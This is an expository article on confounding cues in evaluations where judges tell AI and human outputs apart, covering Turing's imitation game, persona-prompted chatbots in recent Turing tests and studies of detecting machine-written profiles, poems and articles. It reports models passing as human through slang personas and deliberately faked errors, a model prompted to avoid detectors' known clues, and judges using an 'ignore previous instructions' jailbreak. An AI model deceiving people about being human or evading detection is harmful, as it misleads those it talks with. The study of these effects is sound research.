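# Confounding cues in evaluations where a judge tells AI outputs apart

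## What a judge is asked to do, and how an irrelevant cue can decide the verdict

Evaluations of artificial intelligence often ask a judge, either a person or another AI model, to compare two outputs and say which one a human wrote or which is the better answer. Researchers count the verdicts and use the count as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as intelligence, moral quality or correctness. But the judge sees the whole output, including its length, layout, tone and small errors, and any of these can decide the verdict. For example, a judge asked which answer is correct may choose one because it is longer.

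The *target trait* is the property evaluators want to measure. A *cue* is any observable feature of an output that a judge can use, such as the number of words, bold type, a joke or a typing error. A *confounding cue* differs between the outputs being compared and affects the verdict, but is not the target trait. Whether a cue is confounding therefore depends on the target trait. Misspelt words are a confounding cue in a test of medical knowledge, but not in a test of spelling.

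### Naming the source and choosing the better answer

In an identification task, the judge has to name the source of an output. In the Turing test, for example, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a program and has to pick out the person. Sorting essays into human-written and machine-written ones is also an identification task. Researchers usually count the judge's failure as the machine's success, but they disagree about what that success shows. Alan Turing, the mathematician who devised the test, wanted evidence about thinking. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the test as being, at its core, a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing.

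In a preference task, the judge says which of two outputs is better, more helpful or more moral, and the verdict counts as evidence of quality. Chatbot arenas, public sites where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, use these verdicts to rank models, typically with a Bradley–Terry model, which computes one strength score per competitor from wins and losses. Developers also train new models on similar judgments.

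An identification task has an answer key that records who wrote each text, so an experimenter can count the judge's errors and check which features really separate the two sources. Most preference tasks have no key. Unless the question has a checkable solution, the experimenter can't look up which answer should have won, or tell from the votes alone whether a judge prefers better answers or just neater layout.

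Both tasks commonly use a *forced choice*, in which the judge must pick one of two options, so blind guessing gives 50%, the chance level. The *win rate* of an option is the share of comparisons in which judges choose it. Some studies instead show one item at a time, which allows a judge to call everything human. Jones and Bergen expect the paired version of the Turing test to be harder for the machine, partly because the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two is a person and can compare the program with a real human instead of an imagined one.

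### Turing's attempt to control the cues

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a three-player game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

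This design compares interrogators' error rate with the machine to their error rate in the game between a man and a woman, which need not be 50%. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) pass a machine if interrogators are no better at spotting it than at telling the man from the woman. Turing also wrote that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Later organisers treated this figure as a pass mark, but Temtsin and colleagues point out that it was only a forecast.

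The interrogator receives the players' answers in typed form, ideally by teleprinter, so that tone of voice cannot reveal who is answering, and can neither see nor touch the other players. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, trace the same principle to his 1948 report, which described a chess version with the moves passing between two rooms. Turing said in a 1952 BBC discussion that nobody interested in thinking cares that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

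Typed text still carries cues, though. Turing's critics objected that an interrogator could set a few sums and unmask the machine by its accuracy. Turing replied that the machine could get sums wrong. In his specimen dialogue, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error there, but fourteen pages later he writes that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". In the 1952 discussion quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025), he also allowed the machine to wait before answering and to make spelling mistakes.

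The teleprinter hides voice and appearance from the judge, whereas permission to fake errors leaves the errors visible but makes them useless as evidence, because a program can easily produce typing errors. Kabbach cites a 1993 complaint by Fostel about the first Loebner Prize contest, an early public Turing test held in 1991. A program there had used calculated typing errors to pass for human, which Fostel thought was a major step towards passing the test but not a convincing step towards intelligence. Kabbach and Fostel disagree about the trait being tested. On Kabbach's reading, Turing was after normal, average intelligence, and normal people make mistakes, so mistakes are part of the trait. Even on that reading, however, the machine has to make the mistakes that ordinary people would make, and a routine that scatters typos at random can convince a judge without meeting that standard.

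Turing conceded that a machine might lose his imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. Losing therefore shows little about a machine's intelligence, and how much winning shows depends on which cues led to the judge's verdict.

### Cue validity and cue use

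Psychologists had terms for this problem before chatbots existed. Egon Brunswik, who studied how people perceive size and distance, represented judgment as a lens, an analogy he took from his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge who uses cues to infer a fact that the judge cannot observe directly. A cue's correlation with the fact is its *cue validity*, and its correlation with the judgment is its *cue use*. The correlation between the judgment and the fact is the judge's achievement, or accuracy.

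Brunswik called cue validity "ecological validity". According to *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, the psychologist Martin Orne later adapted the phrase to mean that an experimental finding holds outside the laboratory.

In an early application from 1955, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe, Kenneth Hammond asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of a Rorschach inkblot test. Their estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. Because Hammond had the real scores, he could also compute how well each factor predicted IQ and how heavily each clinician relied on it. Researchers have since repeated this kind of analysis many times, and *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) pooled statistics from 249 task environments.

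Those statistics come from an equation that splits achievement into parts:

$$r_a = R_s\,R_e\,G + C\,\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the cues together predict the truth, $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge's verdicts follow the cues, and $G$ measures how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that predicts the truth. $C$ captures any agreement that the linear model of the cues misses. If $R_e$ is 0.56, a perfectly consistent judge with perfectly matched weights reaches an achievement of only 0.56. If $G$ is negative, greater consistency lowers the judge's achievement.

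The value 0.56 comes from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which asked language models whether hotel reviews were genuine and related their answers to fifteen cues. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length barely correlated with the truth (0.03). The rate of first-person pronouns was the most valid single cue, with a correlation of −0.33, but the models did not use it. A judge that fails to use good evidence needs a different remedy from one that has too few valid cues, because with too few valid cues even an ideal judge would do badly.

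A confounding cue, in these terms, is one with substantial use and little validity for the target trait.

### A judge who adds up cues

A small model shows how much damage such a cue can do. Let a judge compare answers A and B. Write $\Delta T$ for A's lead over B in the target trait and $\Delta S$ for its lead in style. The judge attaches a weight to each and picks A when

$$w_t\,\Delta T + w_s\,\Delta S + \varepsilon > 0,$$

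where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, such as lapses of attention. If the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability that A wins is $\Phi(w_t\Delta T + w_s\Delta S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose $w_t = 1$ and $w_s = 0.5$, so that a unit of the trait counts for twice as much as a unit of style. A is the worse answer, with $\Delta T = -0.5$, but it is much more polished, with $\Delta S = +2$. The sum is $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$, and $\Phi(0.5)$ is about 0.69, so A wins 69% of the time. If the two answers were equal in style, the sum would be −0.5 and A would win 31% of the time.

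| A's lead in style ($\Delta S$) | Weighted sum | How often the worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 93% |

The judge in this example gives more weight to the trait than to style. But a cue's effect on the verdict is its weight multiplied by how much the outputs differ in it, so a cue with a modest weight can decide the verdict if the outputs differ greatly in that cue and only slightly in the trait. Style therefore matters most between competitors of nearly equal quality, which is where people most want a comparison to be informative.

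Recruiting more judges makes this worse, because noise averages out over many verdicts but a shared preference for polish does not. If 101 judges with these weights and independent noise vote on the pair, the majority picks the worse answer more than 999 times in 1,000. When the two answers are equal in style, the majority picks the better one just as reliably.

A style difference can reverse the ranking only if it consistently favours the weaker system. Suppose the weaker system leads by 2 in style on half of the questions and trails by 2 on the other half. Its win rate is then the average of 69% and 7%, or about 38%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap looks smaller than it is.

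This model is a simplification, because real judges differ in their weights and cues overlap. An answer may be longer because it contains more correct material, in which case part of its length belongs under $T$. Length can also be a mediator, a step on the causal path from an AI model's habits to the votes it receives. The simplified model is useful mainly because it requires an evaluator to state what belongs under $T$ and what belongs under $S$.

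### What 50% can mean, and what less than 50% means

In a Turing test, let A be the program and B the person, and let the judge pick whichever seems more human. $T$ now stands for the cues that separate people from programs, and $S$ for the cues that judges only believe do so. A win rate of 50% for the program means that the weighted sum is zero on average, which can happen in several ways. The program and the person may not differ on any cue. The judges may be guessing, so that their weights are close to zero or noise outweighs the cues. Or valid and invalid cues may cancel, as in the second row of the table, where the program answers questions a little less like a person but uses a little more slang.

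Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators were just guessing. Interrogators took it for the human in only 23% of its games, so they were plainly not guessing at random. Cancellation is still possible, because judges who can spot a crude program may still respond to a true signal and a false one that offset each other when they meet a better program. To find out, an experimenter has to change the suspected cue and see whether the 50% rate changes. The experiment also needs enough verdicts, since with 100 of them, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

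When judges in a forced choice correctly pick the human far less than half of the time, they can't just be guessing. They must be noticing a real difference between the human and the AI but mistaking the AI's traits for human ones. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did this with GPT-4.5, which they took for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a slangy young introvert.

When items are shown one at a time, a low score needs more careful interpretation, because a judge can score low just by favouring one answer. Laubrock's collection of German chat messages held 61 by students and 239 by AI models, so a judge who always answered "human" would be right on only 20% of them. He therefore uses signal detection theory, which separates *sensitivity*, how well the judge's evidence tells the two classes apart, from the *criterion*, how ready the judge is to give one answer rather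 than the other. A judge who leans towards "human" needs more evidence before answering "AI", but the extra amount is the same for every text. This leaning cannot make the students' messages look more machine-like to the judge than the models' messages, so sensitivity below chance means that the judge has the order of the evidence reversed. Most of the post-trained models in his study did this on these messages. Several treated long words and adjectives as signs of a machine, although in this collection they were more common in the students' writing, and $G$ for most of the models was between about −0.5 and −0.6.

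### The cues that recur

A judge can mistake length for thoroughness or sincerity, as in the hotel reviews. Formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, makes an answer look organised whatever it contains. Readers can easily mistake fluent prose for command of the subject. An answer can have a polite, warm or confident tone and still be wrong. Human-like errors are typos, hesitations and self-corrections, which Turing let his machine fake.

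The same cue can affect the verdict in opposite ways in the two kinds of task. *READER* (2026), a work on detecting AI-generated text, lists smooth "editorial" prose, checklist-like organisation and a consistently polite, helpful tone as signs of a machine, and uneven texture and self-repairs as signs of a person. A judge asked to pick the better answer may well prefer the smooth, orderly, polite one.

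## Telling a person from a program in conversation

A judge in a live chat can choose the questions, unlike a reader of a finished text. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, in which the examiner finds out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". A judge who asks such probing questions should be hard to fool with conversational style alone. But in the Turing tests that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run since 2023, judges mostly make small talk and go by how the other party writes.

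### The first tests, with one partner at a time

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), visitors to a website chatted for up to five minutes with a hidden partner, the *witness*, and then said whether it was a person or an AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of the 855 games it played with its best prompt, the written instructions that set a model's behaviour. Human witnesses passed in 66% of their games, and ELIZA in 22%. GPT-4 did much worse with other prompts, down to 6% with one that played only 18 games. Judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social or emotional traits such as humour or a lack of personality (27%), and seldom mentioned knowledge or reasoning.

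Three pairs of prompts in that study differed only in how many spelling and grammar mistakes they told the model to make. In each pair, the version with more mistakes passed more often: 24% against 20%, 50% against 35%, and 39% against 12%. This is weak evidence, because the 12% comes from just 16 games and the website steered players towards prompts that were already winning, but it is the closest these studies come to changing a single cue. More sloppiness did not always help. The best prompt was a lightly revised, less informal version of one that had scored 39%, and judges caught models for being too casual as well as too formal.

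The designers of Human or Not?, an online game with two-minute chats, also gave their bots intentional imperfections, along with backstories and slang (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*). More than 1.5 million people played, and they recognised bots only 60% of the time.

Jones and Bergen ran their test on a public website open to anyone, and some of their human witnesses pretended to be bots for fun. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with random assignment and preregistered hypotheses. GPT-4 passed 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and people 67%. When they gave the same prompt to the newer GPT-4o and recruited undergraduates, the model passed 77% of the time and people 71%. Judges still saw one witness at a time, so a high score could come partly from a general tendency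 to answer "human".

### One model, two manners

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) removed that possibility by making the judge choose between a person and a program. The paper is the published version of their 2025 preprint, with an added experiment. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge typed to both witnesses on a split screen, and after at most five minutes picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The programs waited before replying, longer for longer messages, so that judges could not identify them by their speed. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in a little over four minutes.

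GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. In the short prompt, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave it the game instructions and some recent news. The *persona* prompt added a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Every judge was supposed to face both models with the persona, one of the two again without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o as a weaker comparison. The table gives each program's win rate.

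| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score confirms that judges could tell a person from a program when the program was crude enough. But with the short prompt, which had no persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 scored only 13 percentage points higher, though it is far more capable than a set of pattern-matching rules from the 1960s. Adding the persona raised its score by another 37 points, from 36% to 73%. In the model of a judge who adds up cues, this means the persona moved the weighted sum by almost one standard deviation of the judge's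 noise. For LLaMa the shift was about half as large.

The underlying model and the judge's task were the same under both prompts, so the persona caused the difference. It is harder to say which part of the persona mattered, because the prompt changed vocabulary, temperament and apparent interests together. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it did best of the five they tried in an exploratory study, so the 37-point difference is the effect of a well-chosen manner. An arbitrary change of manner would probably have a smaller effect.

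### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 185 of 254 games, more than guessing would explain, so they were detecting a real difference but mistaking which one was the human. Reversing their verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time.

When GPT-4.5 played without the persona, judges identified the human in 64% of games, so they were detecting some sign of a machine. If the persona had only hidden such signs, their accuracy would have fallen to 50%. With the persona, it fell to 27%, so the persona must also have added signs that judges associate with people, and more of them than the real people showed.

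Slang is a likely confounding cue. In the 2023 study, judges who mistook an AI for a person often cited its informal tone, such as slang and abbreviations, but judges who correctly recognised a person rarely did. Judges often mentioned a plausible backstory for real people and seldom for programs.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, have since shown that the transcripts remain distinguishable. They gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns in language models' writing, picked the human conversation in 89% of pairs, and the persona made little difference. The original human judges had been right in 69% of the pairs without a persona and 40% of those with one. GPTZero's developers may have trained it on output from the same models, but that could only help because the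 transcripts contain detectable differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, call this a failure of readout, in which the text contains information about its source but the judge doesn't extract it. They contrast it with a failure of encoding, in which the text contains no such information.

LLaMa's 56% averages two groups that behaved differently, which makes it look closer to indistinguishability. The undergraduates' 45% is compatible with guessing, but the Prolific workers' 65% is too high to be explained by guessing and reflects the same kind of error that judges made with GPT-4.5.

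Jones and Bergen accept that a score significantly above 50% might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people differ too. If two humans competed as witnesses, judges might find one's manner more convincing, and a program could outdo most people at seeming human just as it could outdo them at writing poetry. This is reasonable, but it concerns what judges expect of people and no longer supports the claim that judges cannot tell people from programs.

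### What judges asked, and the reasons they gave

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or occupation, and in 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Accuracy was highest when a judge said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been shrewder. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that training data contain so much writing about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that a model can easily imitate it.

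The most common reason for a verdict was linguistic style (27%), for example that a witness had made a typo. The flow of the conversation came next (23%), and many judges could offer only a hunch. Verdicts were more accurate when they rested on how directly a witness handled questions or on the witness not knowing something, but judges gave these reasons less often than style. One judge wrote that a witness didn't know something that any AI should know. A language model can answer most factual questions, so to pass as human it has to pretend not to know things that ordinary people don't know.

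People's stated reasons for a verdict may not be what caused it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) says of the 2023 figures that self-reports suggest a dominant role for style but don't establish that it caused the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues studied short written answers instead of live chat and found only moderate agreement between people's explanations and the features that predicted their choices. The persona experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on judges knowing their own reasons.

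Asking questions may also add less than Turing hoped. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) had 50 people read transcripts of other people's one-to-one games. The readers were right 60% of the time and the original judges 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers' verdicts on GPT-4o depended heavily on its prompt. They took it for human 84% of the time when it was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, 64% when it was told to be sarcastic and moody, and 30% when it was told only to pass as human.

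A shared background may help judges somewhat. In the three-party games, undergraduates identified the human more often than Prolific workers did, whichever program they faced, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or lunch spots. Even so, most of them judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the fellow student, to be the human.

### Longer games and newer models

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which 205 Prolific participants had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5, given the same persona, replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games on Prolific, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but with about 150 games in each condition the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5's lead over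 its human rivals was only marginally significant. The longer games show that a model can keep up a human persona for 15 minutes, but they don't show how much the persona contributed to GPT-5's score, because no model played without it this time.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because training data contain relatively little Finnish and everyday speech differs markedly from the formal written language. They described the experiment to the model and asked it for a suitable prompt instead of writing a persona themselves. The model's persona was a casual, slightly careless young adult, much like the one Jones and Bergen had used. Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the earlier models could appear human but were less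 able to work out what it takes, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 could work out at least some of it when asked.

The Finnish researchers added an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's, which largely removed length as a cue. At the end of 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. With so few games, the result is consistent with a true accuracy of about 35% to 70%. The judges' reasons are more informative, because each judge also gave a verdict and an explanation after every question, 178 in all. Judges who looked for technical weaknesses of language models, or for signs of a personal life, were right more often than wrong, while those who went by language were more often wrong. In 23 rounds a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and 2 of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

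In earlier imitation games, where the impostor was a person from outside the group, language was consistently the most accurate cue, because outsiders make mistakes in the local idiom. ChatGPT 5.2 made no such mistakes, and it used the idiom more noticeably than many of the Finns did. A cue that works against one kind of impostor can therefore mislead judges about another, and these judges were still applying a rule that had worked on people.

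Tests in other formats are harder to compare. Di Maio and colleagues mixed 17 people and 19 language models in three-minute group chats, and participants sometimes mistook models for people. Judges seem to do better in spoken dialogue. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 73% accuracy for human judges of speech-to-speech systems. In speech, judges can hear tone of voice, which Turing's typed answers were meant to exclude.

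### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Critics have long objected that people are poor judges of intelligence because they credit simple programs with minds, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. Judges took ELIZA for the human about as often as GPT-4o, and a test of intelligence should not rank those two as equals. But many judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI, and in the 2023 study some thought it too bad to be a current model. They were reacting more to the absence of a chatbot's usual helpful manner than to any sign of a mind. A persona also had a 37-point effect on GPT-4.5's results without giving it any new ability to reason. Manner is therefore a powerful confounding cue if the target trait is intelligence.

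Jones and Bergen argue that a program in a three-party game may fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed on tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the actual person it is up against. This doesn't hold as a general rule, because a trick can beat a real person whenever judges overvalue it, as the Finnish judges overvalued colloquial language. The data do support a weaker claim, that the right style works only if the model can keep it up while answering whatever the judge asks. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 passed only 14% of its 28 games with the same prompt that took GPT-4 to 50%. Winning is therefore some evidence that a model is capable, but losing under a bare prompt is hardly evidence that it isn't.

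Bergen thinks the test's target trait has changed. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he said in UC San Diego's account, adding that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. On this view, slang, typing errors and gaps in knowledge are part of what the test measures, and so are relevant evidence for a judge, because people write and err in these ways.

This view does not easily explain the 73%, since nothing can resemble people more than people do. Jones and Bergen answer that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. The trait measured is then perceived humanlikeness, and a judge's perceptions can be out of date. Segersven and Henttonen accordingly treat the outcome as depending on the model, its prompt, the knowledge that the human players share, and what those players believe about AI.

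For some purposes perceived humanlikeness is the right thing to measure. Someone worried about fraud wants to know whether a chatbot will fool a stranger, and it is just as dangerous if it does so with slang alone. Someone who wants to know whether a model converses as people do needs a comparison with how people actually converse, and on that question GPTZero's 89% counts against the models. Jones and Bergen say the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been playing an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Changing the game in this way would help, because slang would no longer favour the program and judges would have to find some other difference or guess.

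## Telling machine-written text from human text

A reader of a finished text cannot ask questions, so the verdict depends on which features the reader notices and how they interpret them. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) measured both for short online self-descriptions.

Six experiments with 4,600 participants tested whether people can tell machine-written profiles from human ones. In the three main experiments, participants read Airbnb host profiles, OkCupid dating profiles or freelancer profiles from the job site Guru.com. Half were written by real users and half by GPT-2 or GPT-3, early OpenAI language models that the researchers had further trained on tens of thousands of real profiles from the same sites. Participants identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for high scores nor feedback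 after each answer improved their accuracy.

### The cues judges used and the cues that worked

Halfway through, participants explained one of their verdicts. They cited content, such as family or life experiences, most often (40%), followed by grammar (28%) and tone (24%). Jakesch and colleagues used these explanations only to find candidate cues. They computed about 180 features of each profile and paid another 1,300 people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical.

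They then fitted two regressions with the same 15 features, one predicting whether participants suspected AI (cue use) and the other predicting whether AI had actually written the profile (cue validity). In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the cue goes with AI, and a ratio below 1 means it goes with a human.

| Cue in the profile | Participants suspected AI | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
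| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Participants interpreted repetition and nonsense correctly, but they interpreted grammatical problems, long words, rare word pairs and contractions backwards. For example, they took contractions as a sign of human writing, although the models used more of them than people did. First-person pronouns and family words made a profile seem human but had no significant relation to whether a person wrote it.

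Participants were right 51.7% of the time. A crude rule did better, at 58.8%, by calling a profile machine-written if at least a third of the people marking it found it nonsensical or repetitive. That is still low, so these profiles were hard to tell apart even with valid cues. The people marking the profiles came from the same recruitment sites as the participants, so ordinary readers could notice some signs of machine writing when asked about nonsense, but they lost that advantage when asked about AI.

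### Why shared mistakes differ from guessing

Participants agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing, even though their accuracy was only 51.7%. Jakesch and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so two people who read the same profile gave the same verdict about 54% of the time instead of 50%.

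This sounds negligible, but it adds up over many readers. Let $p_i$ be the share of all readers who would call profile $i$ human, and $\bar p$ the average share. For yes-or-no verdicts,

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

Participants called 53.8% of profiles human, so a kappa of 0.07 implies that $p_i$ has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Roughly one profile in six would convince more than two thirds of readers, and another one in six would convince about 40% or fewer. If everyone guessed, all profiles would be equally convincing, so nobody could write or choose a more convincing one.

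Jakesch and colleagues tested this in the other three experiments. They had the same models write many new profiles, used classifiers trained on the earlier participants' judgments to score how human each would seem, and sampled from the top fifth. New participants judged these profiles to be human-written 65.7% of the time (71% for the job site), compared with 51.6% for unselected machine profiles and 51.7% for profiles by real people. One of the selected freelancer profiles begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and contains almost nothing about the work on offer.

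The gain of 14 points is close to the limit, since with a spread of 13 points even a perfect selector that kept the top fifth would gain only about 18. The experiment shows that selection can make text "more human than human", in the researchers' phrase, without improving the model that writes it. Selection changed many features together, so the experiment doesn't show which cue mattered most.

### Poems that made sense

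In a poetry experiment published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found a similar mistake with a different cue. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each poet, regardless of quality. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, give the participants' success rate at telling the two apart as 46.6%, slightly worse than chance.

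Porter and Machery thought ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand than the human poems, which were often difficult. When participants explained their verdicts, they used phrases such as "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. They apparently expected a person to write clearly and a machine to be muddled. Most participants seldom read poetry, but those with more experience did no better.

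The title of Porter and Machery's article called AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed this in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), observing that nearly all of the machine's poems had four-line stanzas with the same simple rhymes. He proposed a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it has such stanzas with an AABB or ABAB rhyme scheme, or if it is a single couplet or a Shakespearean sonnet. The rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly, and five of its six errors on the human poems are sonnets by Shakespeare. Davis devised it after reading the collection, which inflates its accuracy there, but it was also right about 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology. Readers could therefore have told the two kinds of poem apart, at least in this collection, if they had known what to look for.

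Later experiments used better models and other languages. Marklová and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the openings of Czech poems and asked it for another stanza. Their 126 readers attributed 45.8% of the stanzas correctly, and the more they liked a stanza, the less likely they were to attribute it correctly. Readers gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed were AI-written, although the AI stanzas were rated as high as the human ones or higher. Readers guessed the author before rating the stanza, so it is hard to tell whether liking a stanza influenced the guess or the reverse.

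Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, showed haiku by people and by six models to 144 students at universities in Tokyo. They kept only machine haiku with the correct 5-7-5 pattern and a seasonal word, so that errors in form would not reveal which haiku were machine-written. Students were close to chance on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the much smaller StableLM-7B, and right 59% to 67% of the time on three other small models. They tended to call a haiku human if it seemed fluent and poetic, but these qualities did not predict whether they were right. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates were even less able to tell human and machine poems apart, calling 54% of poems by established poets human and 52% of a model's.

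### Readers who know the signs

Some people who regularly use chatbots for writing or editing detect machine-written text far better than other readers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a chatbot write a counterpart to each, with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. Four freelancers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing identified 57% of the machine articles in the first batch of 60 but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, barely better than chance. Five who regularly used chatbots for writing or editing caught 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged only 3% to 4% of the human ones. These five had no training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

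The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI, as the readers of online profiles had done with long words. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines and attributed neutral prose to AI. The experienced readers knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots do. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. They noticed, for example, that chatbots often list exactly three things, make everyone they quote talk the same way, and end articles on a vaguely hopeful note.

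Paraphrasing the machine-written articles did not fool the readers, whose majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that batch. In their correct verdicts, the readers cited typical AI vocabulary more often for paraphrased articles (88%) than for the originals (70%). Russell and colleagues then paid the five readers to write down the clues they looked for, and told OpenAI's o1-Pro model to avoid those clues. The majority was again right every time, although the readers were less confident.

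One of the five readers called every machine-written article in that last batch human. This reader had come to rely on contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other readers relied on different cues, such as the quotations or the flow of the argument.

Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and the result applies to professionally edited American journalism. Still, the researchers first found one very accurate reader, then recruited four more with similar experience, and all four did well. Studies of other kinds of text offer some support. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, experts in medicine and in the humanities could identify ChatGPT's essays, largely by their language and style. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked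 for AI-written answers in an online survey, and automatic checks also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected. The paper attributes the raters' success mainly to the fact that survey-takers didn't try to disguise the text, and calls human perception a reasonable method "if only for the moment".

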